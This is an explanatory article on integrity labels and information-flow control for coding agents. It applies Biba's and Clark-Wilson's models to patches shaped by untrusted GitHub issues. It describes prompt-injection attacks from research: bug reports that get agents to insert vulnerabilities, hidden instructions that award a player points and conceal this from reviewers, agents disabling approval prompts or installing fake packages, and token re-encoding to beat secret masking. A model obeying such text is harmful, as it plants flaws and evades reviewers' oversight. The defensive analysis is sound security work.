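# Integrity labels on agent-written code and commits influenced by untrusted text

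## Integrity, confidentiality and labels on code

An integrity label marks a piece of data with the least trusted source that may have influenced it. Computer security researchers developed the theory of these labels in the 1970s for systems in which people and ordinary programs exchanged files, and Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model is the best-known result. Software projects now have a new use for the labels, because a language model can write part of a project's code and often works from text that strangers supply. A label on that code lets the reviewer who must accept or reject it see that a stranger's text may have influenced it.

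### From a bug report to a patch

A software project keeps its files and their change history in a repository. An issue is a page where people report a fault or request a feature, and where others can comment. On a hosting service such as GitHub, outsiders can usually open issues on a public repository. A commit is one recorded set of changes to the files. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the main branch, which holds the official version of the code. The maintainers, who have authority over the repository, merge the pull request if they accept it. "Patch" here means the changes themselves, whether they are in a commit or a pull request.

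A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository, edits files and runs commands with some autonomy. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a typical one, which can research a repository, plan changes, make them on its own branch and open a pull request. A maintainer can start a run (one session of the agent, from its task to its output) by assigning an issue to Copilot. According to GitHub, Copilot then receives the issue's title, description and existing comments, but not comments added later, and a run started this way always produces a pull request. If a stranger wrote the issue, or commented on a maintainer's issue before it was assigned, the agent therefore has the stranger's text before it opens any file.

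The rest of the run is a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The program carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next, so everything the model has read stays in the prompt. A single turn may take hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt grows too long, the program replaces it with a shorter version. Anything in the long version may have shaped the short one, so untrusted text can still influence the model after its words have been removed. The loop ends with a message to the user, though Bolin points out that the main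 output is often the code the agent wrote or edited.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

The model receives all of this material as one stream of text. Developers try to separate its parts with tags that mark each one as system instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning or tool output. They then train the model to obey the user and treat tool output only as information. Prompt injection is text that causes a model reading it to follow the text's author instead of its user. It works because the tags do not reliably control which text the model obeys.

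Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity which tag a passage carried. Because the words were the same each time, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then wrapped user-style text from 200 real conversations in the tag for tool output. The probes still classed it as the user's, with an average probability between 76 and 88 per cent depending on the model, while the probability for tool output never passed 20 per cent. The text's style therefore had more effect than its tag. The four models tested had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models. Ye and colleagues argue, though, that stronger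 models resist injection largely by recognising familiar attacks, which is little help against new ones.

Even if the tags worked perfectly, a coding agent would still have to act on untrusted text. A maintainer who assigns it a bug report wants it to use the reporter's description of the fault, and perhaps of the remedy. An agent that treated the report as inert data would have nothing to do. An attacker can therefore pose as a helpful user and ask for a harmful repair. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked harmful requirements into real bug reports and gave them to an agent running on three different models. On average, 51.7 per cent of the attempts produced a patch that passed the project's tests and contained the intended vulnerability. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) found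 harm in the patches from 46 of 51 hostile reports, although in 13 of those 46 cases the harm was only wasted computation or reviewing time.

A project therefore cannot rely on the model to report whose words it followed. Something outside the model has to keep the account.

### Two properties and the labels that track them

Data has confidentiality if it reaches only those allowed to read it, and integrity if only sources trusted to shape it have done so. A password that appears in a public comment violates confidentiality. If a stranger changes the routine that checks passwords and nobody with authority accepted the change, that violates integrity, even if no secret leaks.

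File permissions alone secure neither confidentiality nor integrity. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains that access control and encryption do not directly enforce a policy on where secret information ends up. A permission controls who may open a file, but not where a program sends the contents after opening it. Integrity has the same gap. An outsider without write access to a repository can still influence its code if a coding agent with write access reads the outsider's text.

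Labels close the gap by travelling with the data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an introduction for software developers, breaks the method into three steps. Every piece of data that enters the agent gets a confidentiality label and an integrity label. Anything the agent derives from the data inherits labels from it, which is called propagation. Before each consequential action, a separate piece of software compares the labels with a policy, then allows the action, blocks it or asks a person. This check uses the labels and not the model's opinion, so an issue can't get past it by persuading the model.

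Propagation needs a definite way to combine two labels into one. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the mathematics in 1976: a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, so that data made from two sources always has a well-defined label of its own. For secrets, a label can list the permitted readers. If an assistant reads one message that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see, Microsoft's example runs, then a reply based on both may go to Alex alone, since

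$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}.$$

An integrity label can instead list the possible writers, and when data is combined, the new label includes every writer on the original lists (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). If A, B and C could have written one document and B, C and D could have written another, any of the four may have influenced a text made from both. Combining data therefore tends to lengthen the list of possible writers, while it shortens the list of permitted readers.

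Two exceptions allow a label to move the other way. Declassification is an authorised step that lets more readers see confidential data, as when a company publishes its quarterly results. Endorsement is an authorised step that raises the integrity label of data, as when a maintainer reviews a stranger's patch. Without endorsement, no outside contribution could become a trusted part of a project.

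### Four levels and the minimum rule

Most projects don't want to handle a full list of possible writers, and a short scale of integrity levels serves the same purpose with less effort. The four levels here, from highest to lowest, are merged, approved, unapproved and none. The names come from GitHub, which assigns the levels by an author's standing in the project and by whether maintainers have accepted the item. Roughly, merged covers what is already on the main branch, approved covers text from people with a formal role in the project, unapproved covers text from outside contributors, and none covers text from everyone else.

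On this scale propagation becomes a single formula. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be everything that the agent has read in a run up to the moment it produces an output $y$, and let $I(\cdot)$ be the integrity level. Then

$$I(y) = \min\{I(x_1), I(x_2), \dots, I(x_n)\}.$$

The output is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. Costa and colleagues use the same rule but rank untrusted above trusted, so their least upper bound gives the same label as the minimum does here. In their design, every model response takes the combined label of the whole prompt. They call this conservative, and adopt it because nobody can yet trace precisely which parts of a prompt a model has used. Finer methods try to identify the inputs that mattered and drop the rest.

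The formula implies that $I(y) \le I(x_i)$ for every input. Reading more inputs can lower the output's label but never raise it, so adding trusted material cannot offset an untrusted input.

Whether a low label matters depends on where the output is going. Data is tainted when its label lies below the level that the destination requires: if $R(d)$ is the level required at destination $d$, then $y$ is tainted for $d$ whenever $I(y) < R(d)$. A patch at level none is not tainted for an experimental branch that takes anything. For a main branch that requires approved, it is. (Many writers on security use "tainted" more loosely, for anything that untrusted data has touched.)

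### The archive-extraction example

Suppose a web application lets users upload archives, such as ZIP files, and unpacks them on the server. An archive stores a path for each file, and the unpacking program writes the file to that path. A malicious archive can contain a path that leads outside the intended folder and overwrites something elsewhere on the server. The application therefore has a path check that rejects any archive with a suspicious path.

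Someone outside the project opens an issue reporting that extraction fails on some uploads and proposing to loosen the path check. A maintainer comments on the issue and then assigns it to a coding agent. The agent reads the issue, the comment and twelve files from the main branch, then changes three files: the source file that contains the check, the test for that file, and the dependency manifest, which lists the outside packages the project installs.

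| What the agent read | Number | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the main branch | 12 | merged |
| Maintainer's comment | 1 | approved |
| Outsider's issue | 1 | none |

The formula gives

$$I(\text{patch}) = \min\{\underbrace{\text{merged}, \dots, \text{merged}}_{12}, \text{approved}, \text{none}\} = \text{none}.$$

The prompt also contains the agent's standing instructions and the maintainer's request to begin, but these come from trusted people, so they cannot lower the minimum.

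The patch gets the bottom level even though thirteen of the fourteen items come from trusted sources, because one sentence in the issue is enough to decide what happens to the path check, however many other files the agent reads. If the project averaged the levels instead, with merged counting as 3, approved as 2, unapproved as 1 and none as 0, the patch would score 38/14, or about 2.7, which is close to merged. It would score even higher if the agent had opened more files.

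The label applies to the whole patch. The outsider never mentioned the dependency manifest, but the agent edited it while the issue was in its prompt, so that change is also at level none.

The maintainer's comment does not raise the issue's label either. The comment enters the run as a separate input labelled approved, while the issue stays at none. A comment such as "I can reproduce this" confirms the fault but not the proposed fix. To raise the issue's label, the maintainer would have to endorse the issue itself, through whatever act the project recognises as endorsement.

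### What the label leaves open

The label none on this patch records which sources may have influenced the code, not how much they influenced it or whether the code is correct. The path check may really be too strict and reject harmless file names that contain two dots in a row. In that case the outsider has found a genuine bug, the right fix is to loosen the check, and the patch is correct even though it is tainted for the main branch. The agent may even have ignored the proposal and fixed the bug some other way, and the label would still be none.

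A high integrity label doesn't guarantee that code is correct either. Costa and colleagues note that language models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, for instance by misreading what the user wants. An agent that had read only the twelve merged files could still have broken the path check, and its patch would have reached review labeled "merged". An attacker can also take over a trusted account. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that if this happens to a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments will still count as approved.

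Tests and labels therefore measure different things, and a passing test does not raise a label. In the example, a passing test would also be weak evidence about the code, because the agent rewrote the test for the path check in the same run, with the same issue in its prompt, and the new test is itself at level none.

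## Why preventing leaks does not protect the code

The patch in the archive-extraction example has a confidentiality label as well as an integrity label. Everything the agent read in that run came from a public repository, so anyone may read the patch. A system that only guards secrets would therefore not stop it, even though a stranger's proposal may have shaped it.

### Two policies for one action

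A confidentiality policy concerns who will be able to read the data after an agent acts, while an integrity policy concerns who has influenced the action. Costa and colleagues write one policy of each kind for FIDES, their system for running agents under information-flow control. FIDES attaches a confidentiality label and an integrity label to every tool call and to each of its arguments, the values the model supplies with the call, such as an address or the text of a message.

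The trusted-action policy covers consequential actions. Let $f$ be the tool call, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ its arguments, and $I(\cdot)$ the integrity level, which in FIDES is either trusted or untrusted. The call may go ahead only if

$$\min\{I(f), I(a_1), \dots, I(a_n)\} = \text{trusted}.$$

The permitted-flow policy covers calls that send data somewhere. Let $S(a)$ be the set of people who may read argument $a$, and $C$ the set of people who can read the channel it goes to, such as the recipients of an email. The call may go ahead only if

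$$C \subseteq S(a).$$

Costa and colleagues point out that the permitted-flow policy alone does not prevent prompt injection, because untrusted text can still steer the agent into any action that keeps data among its permitted readers. The trusted-action policy alone lets the agent send secrets to new readers, but only when nothing untrusted has influenced the call. Costa and colleagues assume that such a disclosure is intentional, and call this arrangement a form of robust declassification. Requiring both policies gives the strongest guarantee.

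FIDES can also apply the trusted-action policy to some arguments and exempt others. In one of the paper's examples, the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient must be trusted, but the message itself may draw on an untrusted web search. This is a reasonable compromise for a message, where the worst outcome is usually that it goes to the wrong person. It would be a poor one for a patch, because the danger is in the code itself, even if the agent chose the right repository and branch without outside influence.

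### The public issue and the private repository

A scenario from Microsoft shows how a policy aimed at leaks works on a coding agent. It is based on an attack researchers demonstrated against assistants connected to GitHub. An attacker opens an issue in a company's public repository, asking for information from one of its private repositories to be added as a comment. An employee who can read both repositories has an agent handle the issue, and the agent has the employee's access.

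GitHub's connector for AI assistants can label the files and issues it returns as public and untrusted if they come from a public repository, or private and trusted if they come from a private one. When the agent reads the public issue, its context (everything in the prompt so far) becomes untrusted and public. When it then opens a private file, the context becomes untrusted and private. The policy then stops the agent from posting to a public channel, so the attack fails.

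The block applies only when the context is both untrusted and private. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, finishes its task without interruption. Microsoft's sample policy for messages to a Teams channel works the same way. It allows a message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content, and otherwise asks a person. Satisfying either of the two FIDES policies is therefore enough.

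| Context | Readers at the destination | Trusted-action policy | Permitted-flow policy | Both required | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Already permitted | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted | Some not permitted | Allow | Block | Block | Allow |
| Untrusted | Already permitted | Block | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Untrusted | Some not permitted | Block | Block | Block | Block or ask |

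The archive-extraction patch belongs in the row where the context is untrusted and the readers are already permitted. The issue, the maintainer's comment, the twelve files and the agent's pull request are all public, so no secret leaks and the policy lets the agent finish without asking anyone. If the loosened check accepts a path that leads outside the intended folder, the agent has proposed a serious vulnerability.

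That vulnerability could cause a leak later. Someone who can overwrite files on the server may be able to take control of it and read its users' data. By then the agent's run is over and its labels do not exist on the server, so a policy that checks only what leaves the run can't prevent the leak.

The lenient policy still has a practical justification. An agent that fixes bugs in a public project rarely needs to publish anything private, so blocking leaks rarely gets in its way. It does need to read strangers' bug reports, and the trusted-action policy would stop it from acting on any of them. The labels make this worse by marking the repository's own merged files as untrusted too. Microsoft also offers the strict rule that untrusted data may never influence a consequential action, and counts opening a pull request among the high-stakes actions. The gap in the scenario therefore comes from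 the choice of policy, since the same labels could support a stricter one.

### What issue text alone can do to code

Attackers do not always want secrets. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports a search of about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that is hidden from human readers but visible to agents. After checking the candidates by hand, Nakibly and Babo counted 43 attacks on other people's agents. In 19 of them the attacker wanted the agent's secrets. Another 16 tried to divert the agent to a side job, and 8 tried to forge its verdict, for example by making an agent that sorts new issues accept one as already vetted. Leak prevention does little against the other 24, although 11 of the side jobs were copies of a single request for stars (GitHub's public bookmarks) from one account.

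At least one of the side jobs targeted the code itself and would not have leaked anything confidential from the project. The owner of a small game bot on the chat service Discord has a coding agent implement the feature requests that players submit through the bot. One player's request for a new command included hidden instructions to make the command also give that player a million points and to conceal this from reviewers.

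Nakibly and Babo found about one such attack per 3.3 million items, but they looked only for hidden text. Their count would miss a harmful proposal written in plain view, like the one in the archive example.

The hostile bug reports of Trad and colleagues were proposals of that kind. The researchers took 150 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects with tests for each fix. They had a language model write five hostile versions of each report, 750 in all, with one version for each type of vulnerability: running an attacker's commands, loading unsafe data, writing files to a path the attacker controls (the same type of fault as in the archive example), exhausting the machine's resources, or protecting sensitive values with a weak hash.

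An attack counted as a success only if the patch passed the tests and the repaired code would run the vulnerable part. The tests included failing ones that the fix should make pass and passing ones that should keep passing. The percentages are shares of all attempts.

| Model | Passed tests, original reports | Passed tests, hostile reports | Contained the vulnerability | Passed and contained it |
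|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3 | 63.5 | 81.7 | 52.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3 | 64.1 | 76.3 | 48.5 |

The hostile reports hardly affected how often the agent fixed the original bug, so nobody would have noticed the attack from a drop in the pass rate. With GPT-5-Mini the agent even fixed the bug more often, perhaps because the hostile reports gave more detailed instructions. Among the patches that passed the tests, between 74 and 83 per cent contained the vulnerability (the last column divided by the pass rate for hostile reports).

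Two features of the design raise these rates. First, the researchers kept a hostile report only if it had already led a trial agent, running on a different model, to insert the vulnerability. The rates therefore describe an attacker who tests reports in advance, which is easy for anyone with access to a coding agent. The second feature is the wording of the request. When the researchers reran an earlier collection of hostile reports on the same three models, only 18.8 to 26.4 per cent succeeded.

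The study also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, but only on the 206 reports that had already succeeded against all three other models. It produced vulnerable patches that passed the tests in 85.4 per cent of attempts. Even if it had resisted all of the remaining 544 reports, it would have failed on about 23 per cent of the full set, and its rate there lies somewhere between those two figures. The study covers one agent design and mostly Python projects. It included no human reviewer, so it measures how many vulnerable patches would reach a reviewer but doesn't show how many the reviewer would accept.

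In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) tested three commercial products, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They placed malicious requests in issues and in related material such as comments and PDF files, and 66.5 per cent got past every safeguard. Almost all the refusals came from the models, and the products around them added little protection. However, the test cases had little variety. According to Promptfoo's catalogue entry on the study, *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the researchers derived 696 malicious variants from only six genuine issues in two Python projects. They ran each variant in six combinations of product and model, for 4,176 runs.

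Singh and colleagues measured unsafe actions during a run, not whether the agent produced a vulnerable patch that passes its tests. Vaughan, in a blog post also titled *IssueTrojanBench*, reports the rates by type of attack. Agents installed a fake software package in 96.6 per cent of the relevant runs, changed configuration files to switch off approval prompts in 84.7 per cent, created hidden scripts that contact an attacker's server in 59.8 per cent, and wrote programs that overload the machine in 24.9 per cent. The two most successful attacks do not require the agent to send private information to anyone. Vaughan also reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 refused every request for a hidden script or an overload, yet still installed the fake package in 83.3 per cent of cases. Models may therefore be better at refusing requests that look dangerous than ones that look routine, such as installing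 a package.

Attacks that people have actually posted seem to work much less often. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them. Many of those attacks followed the familiar pattern of trying to override the agent's instructions, whereas the reports that Trad and colleagues wrote read like ordinary repair requests.

### Undoing the harm and testing for it

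A leak is also harder to undo than a bad patch that hasn't been merged. Once an agent has posted a private file in a public comment, anyone may have copied it, even if the comment is later deleted. The project can replace a leaked password, but not a customer's records or an unpublished design. A bad patch sits on its own branch until a maintainer merges it, and rejecting it leaves the main branch unchanged. A confidentiality check must therefore happen before the agent acts, while an integrity check on a patch can wait until the merge. This allows a milder response than the trusted-action policy, in which the agent may write the patch and the project holds it until someone has reviewed it.

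The extra time applies only to the patch. Commands the agent runs take effect at once, and a fake package can do its damage during installation, before any pull request exists. The extra time also ends with the merge. After a release, a maintainer can revert the commit, but copies already installed stay vulnerable until users update them.

Code is also easier to check because people can run it and look at the result. In the archive example, a maintainer can give the new check a path that leads outside the folder and see whether it is rejected. Secrecy has no equally direct test because it depends on what an observer could learn, not on whether one output looks right. FIDES enforces a property called explicit secrecy, which Costa and colleagues define by comparing two data stores that differ only in their secrets. The same sequence of steps must leave everything an outsider can see identical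 in both, which a single harmless-looking run can't establish.

Even under this definition, an observer may learn a little from which tools the agent chooses to call. Costa and colleagues accept that gap because closing it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Searching the output for known secrets is no substitute. Nakibly and Babo describe an attack that told an agent to re-encode an access token, which defeats GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs.

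Testing helps less than it seems to, because a test covers only behaviour that somebody thought to check. In the study by Trad and colleagues, every successful attack had passed the project's tests. Of the vulnerability scanners the researchers then tried, Semgrep, which looks for known dangerous patterns, flagged 31.6 to 39.6 per cent of the successful attacks, and Bandit, a similar tool for Python, flagged 10.4 to 13.2 per cent.

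Language models did somewhat better as judges when they saw the report, the patch and the scanners' findings together. They classified 65.9 per cent of cases correctly on average, and the best model reached 75.8 per cent. In 359 of 600 sampled missed attacks, the judge mistook the harmful part for an ordinary repair or feature. Showing that a patch contains no hidden fault may be nearly as hard as showing that a run leaked nothing, but the project has the finished patch and time to examine it before anything depends on it.

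### Leaks that an integrity filter misses

Conversely, integrity controls do not prevent leaks. GitHub's filter keeps text below a chosen integrity level away from an agent, but its designers state that it "cannot prevent leaks across repos". Their system labels data from private repositories and tracks where it goes, but does not yet block it from reaching the wrong destination.

Such a leak can happen without an attacker. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent that can read the company's private repositories to write release notes for a public project. The agent finds a description of a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed, and puts it in the notes. An integrity filter would not remove the description, because everything the agent read came from trusted people. On GitHub's scale, every item in a private repository counts as approved or higher, so a filter set to approved would let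 the agent see it. GitHub relies on other defences to limit the damage, including a network firewall and restrictions on what an agent may write, but they would help little here because the maintainer asked the agent to publish the notes.

The permitted-flow policy would catch the mistake, because the readers of a public page include people who are not allowed to read the private repository. Microsoft's sample policy would miss it, because the context is trusted and the policy would treat the disclosure as deliberate. Until a system enforces the permitted-flow policy, the simplest protection is to give the agent access only to the repository it is working on.

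## Biba's rules applied to a repository

A project that labels its runs and patches still needs a rule for what a run may do after it reads untrusted text. Kenneth Biba compared several such rules in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for a US Air Force project to build a secure version of the Multics operating system. The military's existing rules dealt with disclosure, and a single secrecy level can't express both who may read data and who may change it. Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes that many programs need to read but very few should be able to change, because military planners would depend on it in an emergency.

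Biba distinguished direct sabotage, such as an attacker overwriting a file, from indirect sabotage, in which the attacker supplies bad data or code and a trusted program does the damage by using it. File permissions already stop an outsider from overwriting a project's path check. If the issue in the archive-extraction example is hostile, it is indirect sabotage.

Biba's rules apply to subjects, which act, and objects, which hold information. In a repository, a run of the coding agent is a subject, and issues, comments, files and branches are objects. Biba gives a subject an integrity level within its user's range and no higher than its task needs. The archive run starts at the merged level because a maintainer with authority to merge launched it and its task is to change a file on the main branch.

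### Strict integrity

The rule that people usually mean by "the Biba model" keeps every level fixed. Let $I(s)$ be the level of run $s$ and $I(o)$ the level of object $o$. Then

$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } I(s) \le I(o),$$

$$s \text{ may write } o \text{ only if } I(o) \le I(s),$$

$$s \text{ may call on another subject } s' \text{ only if } I(s') \le I(s).$$

The first two conditions are nicknamed "no read down" and "no write up". The third stops a low-level run from getting a more trusted program, such as a release script with the project's signing keys, to act for it.

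Biba proved that these conditions block indirect sabotage through any number of steps. Suppose information passes from object $o_1$ through subject $s_1$ to object $o_2$, and so on to $o_{n+1}$. Each read requires $I(s_i) \le I(o_i)$ and each write requires $I(o_{i+1}) \le I(s_i)$. Chaining the inequalities gives

$$I(o_{n+1}) \le I(s_n) \le I(o_n) \le \dots \le I(s_1) \le I(o_1),$$

so information never reaches a level above the one where it began.

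In the archive example, this protection is complete, but no starting level lets one run both read the report and repair the file. A run at merged may read the twelve files from the main branch, but not the issue or the maintainer's comment, which is only at approved. It could write to the path check but has no way to learn what is wrong with it. If the maintainer started the run at none instead, it could read everything but write only to objects at none, so the fix would never reach the main branch.

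Biba nevertheless recommended strict integrity for the Air Force system, because it gave the most protection that was practical and was easy to understand. He conceded that it would be too cumbersome in some environments, and suggested the ring policy for them.

### The ring policy

The ring policy drops the condition on reading and keeps the other two, so a run may read anything without changing its level. In the example, the agent reads the issue and edits the path check on the main branch. The agent and the file both stay at merged, so the labels don't record that the issue influenced the code.

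The ring policy is safe only if the subject can check what it reads. Under the MITRE report, the subject is responsible for that check, and somebody is expected to verify its program. Lecture slides from Purdue University state that the ring model trusts subjects to process their inputs correctly and to produce output of a certain integrity level. A small program that accepts only a date in a fixed format might deserve that trust, but a language model doesn't. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, argues that a system's designers must treat the model as an untrusted component, because attackers keep finding ways past the defences trained into it. A maintainer who keeps no labels and lets an agent push to the main branch with the maintainer's credentials has in effect applied the ring policy to the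 agent.

### The subject low-water mark

Under the low-water mark for subjects, a run may read anything but sinks to the level of the lowest thing it has read:

$$I(s) \text{ becomes } \min\{I(s), I(o)\} \text{ whenever } s \text{ reads } o.$$

The conditions on writing and on calling other subjects stay the same, and Biba's proof still applies. The archive run stays at merged while it reads the twelve files, drops to approved when it reads the maintainer's comment, and drops to none when it reads the issue. From then on it can write only to a branch at none. The fix is on a branch that the main branch does not depend on, and the taint is still visible.

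The order in which a run reads its inputs does not affect its final integrity level, but it does affect what the run can do before reaching that level. An agent that edited files on the main branch before opening the issue would have made those edits legitimately at the merged level. Copilot receives the issue in its first prompt, so its level drops before the run does anything.

Biba thought the low-water mark rule had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program that reads one low-integrity file can lose the right to save its results, and it has to start again to recover. *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, a page from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, calls this self-revocation. It still rates the low-water mark as strictly more usable than strict integrity, which requires someone to choose the right level for each program in advance.

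*LOMAC* (Fraser 2001), an add-on for Linux, is the best-documented attempt to use the rule in practice. It has two levels. System programs and configuration files are high, and ordinary users' files and programs that use the network are low. A file's level never changes, but a high-level process that reads a low-level file becomes low, and any process it then creates starts low. LOMAC treats the network as a low-level file, so a high-level program becomes low the first time it receives data from the network.

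*LWM* (Fraser 2000), a message to a mailing list for FreeBSD developers, gives an example of self-revocation. A user runs one program that lists the machine's processes and passes the list to a second program that displays it. The first program reads low-level data, which lowers its own level, so it can no longer write to the high-level channel between the two, and the user sees an empty screen. Fraser solved this by lowering all the programs in such a job together. Stony Brook's later system instead refuses to open the low-level file, so the program fails early, at a step where programmers usually expect failures.

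Coding agents can avoid most of this trouble if each run starts with its own branch at level none, because a drop in the run's level then doesn't cut it off from anything it was using. Fraser's solution still matters when several copies of a model share a task. If one copy reads the issue and sends a summary to another, both have to drop in level.

LOMAC disrupted users little because it put its boundary roughly where Linux already separated the administrator's files from everyone else's. Fraser reinstalled it on the workstation of his laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to tell the scientist, who was using the machine only lightly and noticed nothing for 11 days. An earlier version with three levels was more intrusive, because users had to open separate text editors for files at different levels.

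Even with two levels, Fraser had to exempt some programs from sinking, including `pump`, which changes a computer's network settings on instructions from a remote server; `syslogd`, which copies messages from low-level programs into a high-level log; and `sshd`, through which administrators log in from elsewhere. The first two have to do what the rule exists to prevent. An agent that repairs a main-branch file based on a stranger's report has much the same job. Exempting the agent would bring back the ring policy, and Fraser warns that LOMAC will not stop a trusted program that an attacker has taken over.

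### The object low-water mark

The other low-water mark never blocks a write. It lowers the file as well as the run:

$$I(o) \text{ becomes } \min\{I(s), I(o)\} \text{ whenever } s \text{ writes } o.$$

In the archive example, the agent's integrity label drops to none when it reads the issue. The agent then edits the path check, its test and the dependency manifest directly on the main branch, which lowers the labels of all three files from merged to none.

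| Rule | Can the run read the issue? | Can it then change the path check on the main branch? | Level of the path check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | No | Yes, but without the report | merged |
| Ring | Yes | Yes | merged |
| Subject low-water mark | Yes | No | merged |
| Object low-water mark | Yes | Yes | none |

Biba considered this variant ill-suited to a computer system because it makes improper changes apparent without preventing them, and careless behaviour ends with everything at the lowest level. He saw a use for a version that enforces nothing and records, for each file, the lowest level of information that could have gone into it. He called this the current corruption level, and it is close to an integrity label on code. In his view it could help administrators in a generally benign environment, though it gives notice only after the damage. Late notice is more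 useful in a repository than it was in Multics, because version control keeps the old files, and reverting a bad commit restores both the earlier code and its earlier label.

### How fast the taint spreads

A simple model shows how quickly careless behaviour would pull everything down. Take a main branch of $N = 200$ files, of which $T$ are tainted, meaning here that they have dropped to none. In each run an agent reads $r = 10$ files and writes $w = 2$, all chosen at random and with no outside text. The chance that it reads at least one tainted file is

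$$P(T) = 1 - \binom{N-T}{r} \Big/ \binom{N}{r} \approx \frac{rT}{N},$$

where the approximation holds for small $T$. A run that reads a tainted file taints both files it writes, so the expected number of newly tainted files is about

$$w \cdot \frac{rT}{N} = \frac{2 \times 10}{200}\,T = 0.1\,T.$$

The number of tainted files grows by about 10 per cent a run at first. With one tainted file, each run has a 5 per cent chance of reading it. A run that reads it taints two more files, so each run adds 0.1 tainted files on average.

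The shortcut overestimates the spread in two ways. It adds up the chances of reading each tainted file, although a run that reads two of them is no more tainted than a run that reads one. It also counts every file written as newly tainted, although some already were. Correcting both gives

$$\text{expected new tainted files} = w\left(1 - \frac{T}{N}\right)P(T).$$

| Tainted files | Chance that a run is tainted | New tainted files per run | Growth per run |
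|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.45 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 41% | 0.78 | 7.8% |
| 20 | 66% | 1.19 | 5.9% |
| 50 | 95% | 1.42 | 2.8% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 1.00 | 1.0% |

The approximation works while $T$ is well below $N/r$, which is 20 files here. At $T = 20$ it implies that every run is tainted, but the true figure is about two in three. Growth of 10 per cent a run would taint half the repository in 49 runs, whereas the corrected formula, applied to each run in turn, gives about 100 runs.

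These are averages, and luck matters a lot at the start. If one file is tainted, there is a 36 per cent chance ($0.95^{20}$) that none of the first 20 runs reads it. Which file is tainted matters more, because agents do not read files at random. Taint in a file that agents rarely read may never spread. In the archive example, the dependency manifest is one of the three tainted files. If every later run reads it, every later run is tainted, and the repository gains nearly two tainted files per run from the start.

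New outside text makes taint spread even faster. If one run in five starts from a stranger's issue, those runs alone taint about 0.4 files per run on average, four times what a single tainted file contributes. The rule never removes taint. Even if a run at merged completely rewrites a tainted file, the file stays at none, because that is the minimum of merged and none. To keep the number of tainted files at 20, maintainers would have to endorse or revert more than one file per run, even if no new outside text came in.

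### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Biba's rules don't allow endorsement, because integrity levels can only stay the same or fall. David Clark and David Wilson made an equivalent step central to their own model in a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial security policy. The paper prompted a workshop that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

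Clark and Wilson took their ideas from bookkeeping. A business protects its accounts by allowing changes only through set procedures and by dividing the work among several people, which is called separation of duty. A clerk who can order goods, confirm their delivery and approve the payment can steal easily. If three people do these jobs, they have to collude to steal.

Constrained data items are the data that a business needs to keep correct. All other data, including user input, is unconstrained. Only transformation procedures may change constrained data, and people must certify that each procedure keeps valid data valid. Integrity verification procedures check that the data is valid to begin with. The computer enforces a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and each procedure writes to an append-only log. A procedure that accepts unconstrained input must either turn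 it into valid constrained data or reject it.

These ideas correspond to familiar parts of a software project.

| Clark and Wilson | Repository |
|---|---|
| Constrained data | Files on the main branch |
| Unconstrained data | Issues, comments and patches awaiting a decision |
| Integrity verification procedure | The test suite |
| Transformation procedure | The merge, including the review it requires |
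| List of users, procedures and data | Who may merge changes to which files |
| Separation of duty | An author may not approve their own patch |
| Log | The commit history and the record of reviews |

For the archive patch, the Clark-Wilson model allows the agent to read the issue but requires the merge to be a sound procedure for such input. The model also bars the person who certifies a procedure from running it. The patch clearly violates this separation, because the agent rewrote the test for the path check and then relied on the new test to show that its repair works. A maintainer can restore the separation by running the old test against the new code and having someone else decide whether the test should change.

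The comparison is weak in part because Clark and Wilson require a procedure that takes in unconstrained data to handle every possible value correctly. A bank can build a form that rejects any malformed amount, but nobody can certify that a test suite or a reviewer will reject every harmful patch. Trad and colleagues showed this for tests.

Separation of duty also gives less protection than it appears to in the table. The agent and the maintainer count as two parties, but an agent that does what an issue proposes is not independent of the stranger who wrote the issue. If the maintainer who assigned the issue also approves the patch, only that maintainer has independently judged the change before it reaches the main branch.

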